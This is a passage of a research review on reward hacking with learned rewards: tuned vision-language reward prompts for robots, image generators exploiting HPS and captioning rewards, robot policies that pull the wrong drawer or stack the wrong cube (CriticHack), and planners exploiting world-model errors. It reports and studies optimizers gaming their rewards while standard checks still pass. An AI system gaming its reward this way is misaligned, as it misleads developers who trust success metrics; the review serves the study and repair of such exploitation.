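where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the model correctly rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. With these weights, one extra percentage point of false positives costs as much as missing every success. A prompt that always led to the answer 0 would score 1.000, while the prompt finally chosen for putting a can in a container scores 1.007. Searches do get stuck on prompts that reject everything, so Gumbsch and colleagues run ten for each task and keep the best result.

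| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

The zeros are probably optimistic, because they come from the same three demonstrations used to select the prompt. All three demonstrations also succeed, so the unfinished clips show a robot on its way to success, not an agent that has found a way to exploit the model's errors.

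Some of the new prompts include strange details. One describes a blue stick as red, apparently because it looks red to the model when the gripper is next to it. The prompt for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, probably a marker the simulator draws at the goal. Two alternative prompts for closing a box require the robot to lift the box off the table, although lifting isn't in the task description. These prompts fit the demonstrations, but each ties the reward to a detail that might not accompany success in a different kitchen or under a longer search.

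### What the tuned prompts did for policies

In the main experiments, Gumbsch and colleagues queried the model only at the end of each episode, which takes less compute and stops an agent from collecting the same false positive many times. Imitating demonstrations helped the policies get started. On four Meta-World tasks, even training on the true reward peaked at only about 60–80% success. Demo2Reward did better than every other vision-language reward they tried, improving the success rate by up to 40%, and came close to the true reward on the coffee task.

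Two more tasks used human demonstrations. Demo2Reward beat the original prompt on both, including the square-nut task, where the tuned prompt accepted far fewer clips of the finished task than the original. This fits Huang and colleagues' claim that false positives do more harm than false negatives. It also fits the limit on that claim, since demonstrations guided these policies when they received no reward, much as curiosity guided the agents in Montezuma.

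On a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot, three training runs of about 100 episodes each did as well with Demo2Reward as with the true reward. Success was about 20% higher than with the original prompt. The true success measure checked only whether the gripper was in the right place. The tuned prompt required the lid to rest on the pot without the gripper touching it, so the two scores measured somewhat different things.

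The comparison included one embedding-similarity reward, RoboCLIP, which scores a video by its similarity to a demonstration. Agents trained with it had no meaningful success on any of the four Meta-World tasks. Its raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by a factor of up to 1,000, so Gumbsch and colleagues had to rescale them before training. The failure looks more like the result of a noisy reward than of agents exploiting it, but they don't report whether RoboCLIP's reward rose during training, which would settle the question. RoboReward, a trained reward model, also failed on these tasks, and they suggest that what it learned from videos of real robots may not carry over to a simulator.

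Replacing the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL with the 32-billion-parameter version produced policies that were no better, and sometimes worse. Larger models had generally helped with CLIP rewards, but this result suggests that developers can't rely on scale alone to remove false positives from prompted models.

### When the optimizer controls every pixel

An image generator sets every pixel that its reward model receives, so it has none of a robot's physical limits. Reinforcement learning on image generators therefore shows what happens when almost nothing limits the search for high reward.

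In an early example, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) rewarded an image generator for matching its prompts. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each image, and the reward was the similarity in meaning between the description and the prompt. When the prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals. One image contained the words "sixx ttutttas", presumably for six turtles. The misspelled label was evidently enough for LLaVA to report what the prompt had asked for.

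CLIP has the same weakness. OpenAI showed in 2021 that a CLIP model would classify an apple as an iPod if someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. A robot arm trained on a CLIP reward could learn to turn a printed box towards the camera if the words on it raised the reward.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports less obvious shortcuts in image generators. The team trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on three kinds of reward. One was HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences between images. Another used an object detector to check that the requested objects were present. The third was a multimodal model trained to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

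Training on each reward mostly raised that reward's own score and similar scores. Training on HPS produced vivid, over-saturated colours and lowered the scores for having the right objects in the right arrangement. Training on the other two rewards produced simple pictures centred on the objects and lowered the scores for visual appeal. Under all three, the images often contained distorted tennis rackets, extra limbs or merged objects, such as a person with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the object detector made the changes more moderate, but the bright colours and distortions remained.

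Hong and colleagues then tested whether the rewards could detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one image with visible faults and one without. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is about chance. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and the multimodal model did so in 149. Training a generator on any of these rewards would therefore do little to discourage faults such as an extra arm.

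Their fix resembles Demo2Reward. They used about 200 labelled images to tune a prompt that asks Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model, whether a picture contains unrealistic faults. The additional reward is the probability the model assigns to "no" rather than "yes". This reward was higher for the clean image in 161 of the 202 pairs.

Adding this reward to HPS raised the generator's realism score on a separate benchmark, WISE, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered its visual appeal score from 0.61 to 0.55. Adding it to the other rewards also improved realism. These results don't show how long the fix would last, because the generator could eventually learn to produce faults that the new prompt doesn't cover.

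The same benchmark complicates the claim that the original rewards made the images worse. The generator scored only 0.36 for realism before any reinforcement learning. Training on HPS alone raised this to 0.45, and also raised the scores for following the prompt and for visual appeal. Scores from the fault-detecting reward, which the team also recorded during training on the older rewards, did not meaningfully improve. Some of the extra limbs may therefore be errors that the small generator was already making and that training on those rewards did not correct. The over-saturated colours are better evidence of exploitation, because they appeared under the reward that gives higher scores to colourful pictures, while other measures of the images declined.

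## Robot policies whose successes and wrong-object failures rose together

In most of the training runs described so far, exploitation came with a low success rate, so measuring success would have revealed it. A policy can also learn to exploit its reward while its success rate improves. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues showed this by training simulated robot arms against frozen reward models and labelling every attempt from the simulator's state, which the reward models never received. Their main experiments used two trained reward models, Robometer and RoboReward-8B, and a smaller set used LIV, an embedding-similarity reward.

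### The drawer and the cubes

An attempt at the drawer task succeeds if the robot pulls the middle drawer out by 54 mm or more. The upper drawer starts partly open, and a failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls that drawer out more than 20 mm further. In the stacking task, the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, the decoy, is either blue or almost the same red, and stacking it instead counts as a wrong-object failure.

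Each task has its own diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short sequence of actions by removing the noise in steps. In the main experiments, reinforcement learning adjusted all 252 million parameters of the noise-removing network over 5,040 attempts per run, with one reward at the end of each attempt. The starting policy for the drawer task, trained only on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and made wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

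The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, but their reward was how far the middle drawer actually opened, as a fraction of 54 mm. Any consistent difference between the two groups therefore comes from the reward. The table shows changes in percentage points, measured over 512 test attempts per policy.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failure | Upper drawer pulled out further, in any attempt |
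|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 | +15.7 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 | +14.7 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 | +15.0 |
| True drawer opening (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 | +5.0 |

Wrong-object failures rose in every run with a learned reward. Luo and colleagues then added three more runs each for Robometer and the control. Across all eight runs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the control, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 12.

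The success column overstates Robometer's performance, because an attempt still counts as a success if the robot opens both drawers. Over the eight Robometer runs, success rose by 10.0 points, but only 4.8 points came from attempts that left the upper drawer mostly untouched. In the control runs, successes of this kind rose by 10.8 points.

The published recipe subtracts 1 from the robot's reward at every step, adds Robometer's estimate of progress, and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. On drawer attempts from another part of the study, 89% of wrong-object failures passed this threshold, compared with 73% of real successes. The failures also passed it sooner, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for the successes. Pulling the wrong drawer therefore ended the attempt with a smaller total time penalty.

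Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different cabinet position and a second starting policy, which had already had some training against both reward models. Robometer raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a control raised success by 13.3 and left wrong-object failures about the same. Each test attempt had the same starting conditions before and after training, so they could compare its outcomes directly. Of 2,560 attempts, 302 changed from other failures to successes, 189 changed from other failures to wrong-object failures, and only 45 changed from successes to wrong-object failures. Training mostly turned attempts that had achieved little into attempts that opened either the right drawer or a wrong one.

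### The same policies on a real arm

The behaviour carried over to a real Franka arm facing a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. Luo and colleagues ran the starting policy and three trained policies for each reward without further training, using 120 trials per condition.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
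| Trained on the true drawer opening | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. Each Robometer policy made this mistake in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each control policy did so in 3 to 5. The gains in success are less certain with so few trials.

All the training took place in simulation, so this experiment tests whether the learned behaviour carries over to hardware, not the effect of training on real images. But Robometer made the same error on real images. On videos of the starting policy's trials, it gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59 and successes 0.34.

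### Why the usual checks passed

A developer would normally check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the success rate rises during training. Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, found some support for the first check. They compared reward models of differing accuracy on three simulated tasks, and accuracy on recordings correlated with the success of the resulting policies at 0.83. They also trained a real robot to pull out a drawer, and success rose from 10% to 80%. But they reported only success rates, and the instruction didn't ask the robot to choose between drawers.

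Robometer passes both checks on the drawer task. The first uses the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 against all failures but only 0.539 against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is a weighted average over the two kinds of failure. There were 72 wrong-object failures and 352 others, so

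$$0.850 \approx \tfrac{72}{424}\times 0.539+\tfrac{352}{424}\times 0.914.$$

If every wrong-object failure had outscored every success, the 0.539 would have been 0 and the overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

The second check passes because, under the reweighting rule, weak optimization makes any outcome more common if it scores above the starting policy's average. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 for all attempts, so both outcomes became more common.

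Luo and colleagues scored the same videos again with different instructions to see whether the instruction affected the scores. "Pick up the cup" brought every average close to zero, so the scores clearly depended on the kind of task. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer scored 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for attempts that opened the top one. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin.

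Training on more examples of wrong-object failures might help. Liang and colleagues argue in their survey that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover, unless it connects the instruction to the right object. Luo and colleagues recommend training on videos of the same action applied to another object in the scene. RoboReward was already trained on videos paired with instructions that the robot did not carry out, yet it gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95. Negative examples may therefore need to be much closer to the mistakes a policy makes.

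### RoboReward's false positives in an earlier experiment

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, who developed Robometer, had already found this fault in RoboReward. They used each reward model to train a real robot arm to move a bowl from a dish rack to a cluttered table. They kept a general-purpose robot policy called π0 frozen and trained a second policy to choose the noise from which π0 generates its actions. They also used the reward model to detect when an attempt had succeeded and should end.

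The 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward often gave the top grade of 5 when the robot moved the wrong object. During training it reported 45 false successes and 6 real ones, while Robometer reported 18 real successes and no false ones. The robot's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, compared with 85% with Robometer. A developer who looked only at the success rate would have thought RoboReward was useful here too.

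In a harder task, the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. RoboReward often gave the top score when the corn landed near the pot. The policy trained with it ended up dropping the corn in various parts of the dish rack, and its success rate stayed at 20%. With Robometer, the success rate reached 70%.

The developers of a competing model ran these experiments, and each final success rate is based on 20 trials. Luo and colleagues also found that Robometer's perfect record with the bowl did not extend to drawers, possibly because a bowl looks different from the objects around it, while the drawers of a cabinet differ mainly in position.

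### A prediction made before training

The stacking task let Luo and colleagues test their explanation with a prediction made in advance. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the correct cube half the time and the decoy the other half, and it mostly chose a cube by its position. Training could therefore easily change which position it favoured. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whichever cube that was. Luo and colleagues predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase only if the decoy was always in that position.

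| Placement | Prediction | Wrong cube stacked, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cube first, near-red decoy second | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, correct cube second | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Correct cube first, decoy sometimes near-red and sometimes blue | No increase | 18% → 0% |

In the last placement, Robometer's scores for the attempts with a blue decoy depended more on which cube the robot had stacked. The policy chose much the same position with either decoy, and the scores combined across the decoys favoured the correct cube's position. Success reached 88% and 84% in the two placements where wrong-object failures did not increase. Swapping the two cubes was therefore enough to change whether training with the same reward model reinforced stacking the correct cube or the wrong one, so a good result in one layout is weak evidence about another.

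The same reasoning gives a check that a developer can run before any training:

1. Run the starting policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, from simulator state or by watching the videos.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect them to increase.

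This takes between 120 and 512 attempts, about a tenth or less of a single training run. The rule was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of those predictions before training. It predicts the direction of a change better than its size. For example, it predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points under Robometer, but they rose by an average of 10.2 points over eight runs.

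Choosing the right comparison takes some understanding of the policy. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other attempt, so the check should flag it if its score exceeds the average of all attempts. In stacking, it mainly replaces a correct stack, so its score should be compared with that of correct stacks. When the decoy was in the first position, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, correct stacks 0.73, and all attempts 0.34. The drawer rule would have raised a false alarm, since wrong stacks disappeared during training. The check covers only failures that the starting policy already makes and that someone has thought to label.

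### Putting the other objects back

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem, because wrong-object failures had already risen at the first checkpoint Luo and colleagues evaluated and kept rising. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. A small classifier, trained on 384 attempts with outcome labels from the simulator and used as the reward for the second starting policy, raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying its output by Robometer's score gave no measurable improvement. However, the classifier needs labelled outcomes for each task.

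Their other repair needs no outcome labels. After an attempt ends, the program restores the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It moves every object that the instruction doesn't name back to its starting position, then gives Robometer newly rendered images. If the robot has opened only the upper drawer, the new images show it pulling at nothing, with that drawer still closed. The average score fell from 0.61 to 0.19 for wrong-object failures, but only from 0.64 to 0.61 for successes.

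Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same increases as training on the true drawer opening. On the real arm, the resulting policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. In the stacking placement where the policy had learned the mistake from Robometer, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%.

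Two controls help explain why it works. Rendering the images again without moving anything back left the problem in place, so the improvement did not come from the second rendering. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm reduced the policy's successes from 88 to 25 in 512 attempts. In 85 of the original 88 successes, the policy had nudged another drawer by more than 1 mm.

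The repair requires a simulator that can restore and edit the whole scene, and a list of the objects the instruction names. A robot training in a real kitchen has neither by default. The repair also hides side effects. If the robot opened the middle drawer and knocked a mug off the cabinet, the new images would show the mug back in its place. Hiding side effects is acceptable only if nobody minds what happens to the unnamed objects, or if something else penalizes the damage.

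### The runs with LIV

LIV, the study's only embedding-similarity reward, scores the final camera image by its similarity to the instruction. Luo and colleagues used it only in a more restricted kind of training, which left the diffusion policy unchanged and trained a selector to choose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy. The selector could therefore make some existing behaviours more frequent, but it could do little to produce new ones.

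For the stacking task, they trained four selectors on LIV and tested each with both decoys. With the blue decoy, all four stacked the wrong cube more often and the correct cube less often. The table combines the four runs, with 256 test attempts per row.

| Selector | Correct cube stacked | Blue cube stacked | Mean LIV similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32% | 28% | −0.170 |
| Trained on LIV | 6% | 69% | −0.163 |
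| Trained on the true outcome | 88% | 7% | −0.177 |

This is clear exploitation of an embedding-similarity reward. Similarity rose as success collapsed, and the selectors that learned the task ended with lower similarity than before training. The instruction specified a bright red cube, so LIV was rewarding a mistake that a person would spot at once. The changes in similarity were less than 0.01 but consistent enough to guide training.

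With the near-red decoy, none of the same four selectors stacked the wrong cube reliably more often. None of six LIV runs on the drawer task reliably increased either wrong-object failures or successes. The similarity rose by about 0.022 in four of those runs. In two of the four, attempts that opened neither drawer far enough to count rose by 15 and 17 out of 64. These selectors seem to have raised the similarity in some other way without doing the task, which a count of wrong-object failures doesn't capture.

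Robometer also did worse under this restricted training than its earlier results suggested. Wrong-object failures rose sharply in all five drawer runs. In one run, they rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4. The reweighting rule also predicted these cases. Across 26 combinations of task, reward, algorithm and decoy, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89.

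LIV may do better after fine-tuning on data from the robot's surroundings. When Ma, Liang and colleagues used it to plan actions in a simulated kitchen, the original model succeeded in 1.3% of attempts, and a version fine-tuned on data from that kitchen succeeded in 20.0%. In Meta-World, the success rates were 29.7% and 55.2%. Luo and colleagues used the original model, so their result applies to similarity rewards without fine-tuning.

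### How far the results might generalize

The study covers two tasks, each with an obvious wrong object nearby, and in the drawer task that object was already partly open. The starting policies acted on the wrong object nearly as often as they succeeded. If wrong-object failures had made up 1% of attempts instead of 14%, the same proportional growth would have raised them to just under 2%, a change few evaluations would detect. A stronger starting policy could therefore show a much smaller effect, at least under weak optimization.

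Luo and colleagues chose small policies, each built for one task, so that they could repeat every run. The experiments with π0 suggest that starting from a general-purpose policy doesn't prevent false positives from shaping what a robot learns, but nobody has repeated the full comparison with such a policy. Training against Robometer also stopped while the drawer policies still succeeded in only about a third of attempts or fewer. Under the reweighting rule, much longer training might eventually remove wrong-object failures or make them dominant, depending on whether they score lower or higher than successes. On average, Robometer scored successes slightly higher than wrong-object failures for one starting policy and lower for the other.

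## Planning towards goal images: when latent distance misleads

A policy learns to exploit a reward over many attempts, but a planner can go wrong within a single decision because it searches many candidate plans for one with a low predicted cost. The experiments below all use a cost based on latent distance. When such a planner fails, the cause may be the distance, the world model or the search, and the planner's behavior looks much the same in each case.

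### A maze with one gap

Imagine a grid six rows high, seen from above, with a wall between the third and fourth columns. The only gap in the wall is in the top row, and the goal is the bottom cell of the fourth column. At each step, the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is. Suppose each cell is 1 unit wide and the latent distance between two images equals the straight-line distance between the agent's positions in them.

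| Position of the agent | Steps left to the goal | Latent distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the third column, against the wall | 11 | 1.0 |
| Two cells further up | 9 | 2.2 |
| Top of the third column, beside the gap | 6 | 5.1 |
| Top of the fourth column, through the gap | 5 | 5.0 |
| Two cells above the goal | 2 | 2.0 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |

An agent that starts on the left will move to the bottom cell by the wall, where the cost is only 1. Every plan of ten steps or fewer from there ends at a cost of at least 1, so a planner with such a short horizon can't lower the cost by leaving. A plan of 11 steps can reach the goal, but only one of about 49 million possible sequences does. The cross-entropy method is unlikely to find it, because sequences that go only part of the way score worse than staying put. If the cost were the number of steps left, the planner could reach the goal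 by looking one step ahead.

The world model could also keep the agent at the wall. If it learned from little data near the gap, it might wrongly predict that the way through is blocked. Or the planner might find an unusually large move that the world model wrongly predicts will land the agent on the other side of the wall. The predicted cost of that move is 0, so the planner prefers it to a real route, and the agent runs into the wall. Only this last case is exploitation of the world model, because the planner selected the move as a result of the model's prediction error.

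| Fault | If the predictions were perfect | If the search ran for more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The distance doesn't track progress | The fault remains | Little changes unless the plans also get longer |
| The world model is wrong far from its data | The fault disappears | The effect depends on the errors |
| The planner finds inputs on which the model errs | The fault disappears | The predicted cost falls while real success falls |

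A search can also miss a good plan. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner with the same model, objective and budget would have avoided it. In *IMWM* (2026), planners with perfect predictions still failed, mostly because none of the plans they considered reached the goal.

### Distances that ignore the wall

DotWall, the two-room world that Mylonas and Spyropoulos used to map latent costs, closely resembles this maze. Using plain distances between frozen I-JEPA embeddings, their planner succeeded in 21 of 25 trials when the ball started in the same room as the goal, but only 6 of 25 when it started in the other room.

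They also checked, on rendered images from several new layouts, whether the latent cost ordered pairs of positions the same way as the true path length. The two agreed on 71.9% of pairs over the whole map, but only 48.5%, about chance, for positions across the wall from the goal.

Even exact physical distances can mislead a planner that looks only a few steps ahead, because a robot often has to move away from its target first, for instance to position its gripper before grasping. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested a planner that used the real simulator as its world model and minimized the true distance of the robot's hand and objects from the target, always looking five steps ahead. Over 16 Meta-World tasks, it succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty steps away. A learned world model built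 on V-JEPA 2.1, the successor to V-JEPA 2, reached 40% at twenty steps, so better features or predictions could hardly have helped there.

With the learned model and an image of the finished task as the goal, planning thirty steps ahead instead of five raised success from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Keeping the five-step horizon but using a series of goal images five steps apart raised success from 30% to 76%. However, those images came from an expert's run of the same episode, which a user wouldn't normally have.

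The problem also affects LeWorldModel, which learns its encoder and world model together from recordings of one environment instead of using an encoder pretrained on broad data. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, measured its latent distances in TwoRoom, another pair of rooms joined by a door. The average distance was 15.9 for positions up to 20 units apart and 20.7 for positions 100–120 units apart, but 19.9 for positions more than 150 units apart. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore reduce the latent distance that the planner minimizes. In 26 of 37 failed attempts, the agent finished further from the goal than it had started.

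Yet a simple linear readout recovered the agent's position almost perfectly from the same embeddings. The embeddings contained the position, but the plain distance between them also depended on many features that had little to do with it.

### Learning a better cost

The small network that Mylonas and Spyropoulos train to adjust the embeddings, which they call an adapter, learns from pairs of images in successful runs. If $c(x,g)$ is the adapted cost of image $x$ for goal $g$, the loss for each pair is

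$$\max\{0,\; m+c(x_{\text{later}},g)-c(x_{\text{earlier}},g)\}.$$

The loss is zero once the later image has a lower cost than the earlier one by at least the margin $m$. Failed runs also provide comparisons, because an image that is close in latent space to images from several successful routes should have a lower cost than one that isn't. The program never receives the true path length. For DotWall, it collected 6,121 runs towards 12 goals, and the tests used other goals.

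| Measure | Plain I-JEPA distance | Adapted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Success in DotWall | 54% | 98% |
| Success in DotWall when starting in the other room | 24% | 96% |
| Success in PointMaze, a U-shaped maze | 82% | 96% |
| Pairs of positions in the order of true path length | 71.9% | 85.8% |
| The same, for positions across the wall | 48.5% | 77.1% |

The success rates in each environment come from 50 trials with the same starts, goals and planner settings for both costs. The last two rows, from layouts with the wall and doorway in new places, suggest that the adapter learned more than one fixed route, although nobody ran the planner in those layouts. Covering all the starting positions would take far more runs for a robot arm with several objects than for a ball with two coordinates.

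Singh instead trained a small network to predict how many frames separate two recorded images. For goals 100 steps away, using this prediction as the cost raised success from 26% to 98%, without retraining the encoder or the world model. Using the distance between decoded positions as the cost gave 88%. That distance describes space more accurately than the learned cost, but it can't represent the wall. The learned cost was 24% higher for positions on opposite sides of the wall, at the same physical separation.

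The order was reversed on the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers. Plain distance gave 14%, decoded positions 70% and the learned cost 34%. Singh attributes this to the world model, whose predicted embeddings drifted further from those of real images. The learned cost gave unreliable estimates for these predicted embeddings, even after training on some of them. A learned cost can therefore correct the distance measure and still fail when the world model's predictions are wrong. These results cover one environment and a single training run per model.

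### Straightening the latent path

Temporal Straightening changes the latent space. The route through the gap in the maze doubles back, so its ends are 11 steps apart but only 1 unit apart in a straight line. If the route were straight in latent space and every step had the same length, its ends would be 11 step lengths apart, and plain distance would be proportional to the number of steps.

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, therefore penalize bends during training. If $v_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ is the change in the embedding at time $t$, the loss is

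$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{prediction}}+\lambda\big(1-\cos(v_t,v_{t+1})\big).$$

The penalty is 0 when two successive changes point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

Straightening also helps a planner that uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost. The number of adjustments it needs grows with the condition number, the ratio of the cost's sharpest to its gentlest curvature. For a linear world model, $z_{t+1}=Az_t+Ba_t$, Wang and colleagues prove that a plan of $K$ actions has a condition number of at most

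$$\kappa(B)^2\left(\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{2(K-1)},$$

where $\varepsilon<1$ measures how far $A$ is from leaving the embedding unchanged. If $\kappa(B)=1$ and $K=5$, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces this bound from about 142 to 5. Real world models aren't linear, so the proof explains why straightening might help but doesn't guarantee it.

In the main experiments, a frozen DINOv2 encoder feeds a small trainable network, the projector, which reduces each patch vector from 384 numbers to 8. The table shows success when the agent plans by gradient descent and carries out one plan without replanning.

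| Task | Frozen DINOv2 patches | With a trained projector | With projector and straightening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 53% | 80% | 91% |
| PointMaze, U-shaped | 35% | 44% | 94% |
| PointMaze, medium | 41% | 72% | 83% |
| Push-T | 56% | 70% | 77% |

The projector alone accounts for most of the gain on three of the tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that learning to predict already straightens the latent space somewhat. The evidence for the penalty is clearest in the U-shaped maze, where latent distances also came to match path lengths closely. For goals 50 steps away with replanning, straightening raised success from 72% to 88% in the medium maze but didn't help on Push-T.

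Straight latent paths don't guarantee good planning. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) reports that LeWorldModel had the straightest paths of the models tested on a cube-moving task but planned less successfully.

### Separating the distance from the prediction

One way to tell whether the world model or the distance is at fault is to execute the planner's candidate plans and score the resulting images. If the cost now selects good plans, the world model was at fault, and if it still selects bad ones, the distance was. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran this test on DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which both use a frozen DINOv2 encoder. Their measure is 0 if the cost always selects the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than random selection. The table shows the results for DINO-WM after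 a small search.

| Task | Scoring the predicted outcome | Scoring the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Push-T | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Wall | 0.50 | 0.42 |

In PointMaze, the errors came almost entirely from the world model. On Push-T, perfect predictions would barely have improved the choice, so the latent distance was the main problem.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (Min, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with five kinds of world model. On Push-T, scoring real outcomes improved the choice of candidate for all five. This seems to conflict with Zhang and Li's result, but the two studies used different candidates and judged outcomes differently. Min and colleagues considered only the block, whereas Zhang and Li also required the pusher to be in the right place. On the cube-moving task, the distance gave no useful ranking for any model,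 even when computed from real outcomes.

The flat cost surface that Chahe and colleagues found was largely a world model problem. With their own version of DINO-WM, the cost for a driving robot had no clear minimum around the correct route, so the planner drifted. They made three changes to the world model and kept the DINOv2 encoder frozen. The average error in the robot's heading, over six steps of recorded routes, fell as follows:

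- DINO-WM baseline: 20.3°
- With a different predictor design: 12.1°
- After also training the predictor on its own multi-step predictions: 9.1°
- After also adding the ranking loss: 7.6°

If a disturbed action sequence $i$ strays further from the recorded route than another, $j$, the ranking loss is

$$\max(0,\; m_{ij}+c_j-c_i),$$

where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are their costs and the margin $m_{ij}$ grows with the difference in how far they stray. Sequences that stray almost equally may therefore have almost equal costs. An alternative loss that pushed all reordered action sequences away equally raised the error from 9.1° to 13.8°.

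Because this loss adjusts the predictor, it might improve the ranking by moving predictions away from what the camera would show. Chahe and colleagues keep the ordinary prediction loss to limit this. Their final error was about the same as the 7.7° error of OmniVLA, a large policy that doesn't plan. The test measures closeness to the recorded route, so it penalizes a planner that reaches the goal another way. They also demonstrated the planner on a wheeled robot in places it hadn't seen.

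Sometimes the two faults occur together. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) considers an agent that may cross a risky spot or fall through it. A world model trained on squared error predicts the average of the two outcomes, which shows no fall. The latent distance then measures how close that average is to the goal, not whether the agent can still reach it.

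### Searches that find the world model's errors

To show that a planner exploits its world model, experimenters have to compare predicted and real costs during the search. Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with DINO-WM in PointMaze in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*. As a gradient planner adjusted its actions, the predicted cost fell, but the latent distance from the real outcome to the goal did not. With the cross-entropy method, the two costs stayed close.

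They tried two repairs. One added the planner's own action sequences to the training data, along with the outcomes that the simulator gave. The other was adversarial training, which looks for small disturbances $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ to the embedding and the action that most increase the prediction error, then trains the world model $f_\theta$ to withstand them:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta_z,\delta_a}\lVert f_\theta(z_t+\delta_z,\,a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\rVert^2\right].$$

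| Task | Gradient planner | With the planner's own data added | With adversarial training | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Push-T | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |

Adversarial training narrowed the gap between predicted and real cost, but training on the planner's own data did not. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the main problem was an uneven cost surface rather than missing data. Adversarial training smooths that surface by requiring nearly the same prediction for slightly different actions. If those differences are too large, performance can suffer, presumably because some of them matter.

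The cross-entropy method can exploit a world model too. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran the planner on DINO-WM's Wall task and executed its current plan after every round. Success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The planner solved 122 problems at some point during 30 rounds, but its final plan failed on 64 of them. The failing plan had a lower predicted cost than the successful plan it replaced in every case where they could compare the two.

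This is clear evidence of exploitation and not just of a bad model, because the planner had found working plans and replaced them with plans that only looked better. The error it exploited came from the training data, where the recorded images showed the agent moving two units for each unit of action but the stored positions changed by only one. The world model therefore underestimated how far an action changes the position, and the search found oversized actions that exploited this. Further training on corrected positions raised success to 82% and cut the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%.

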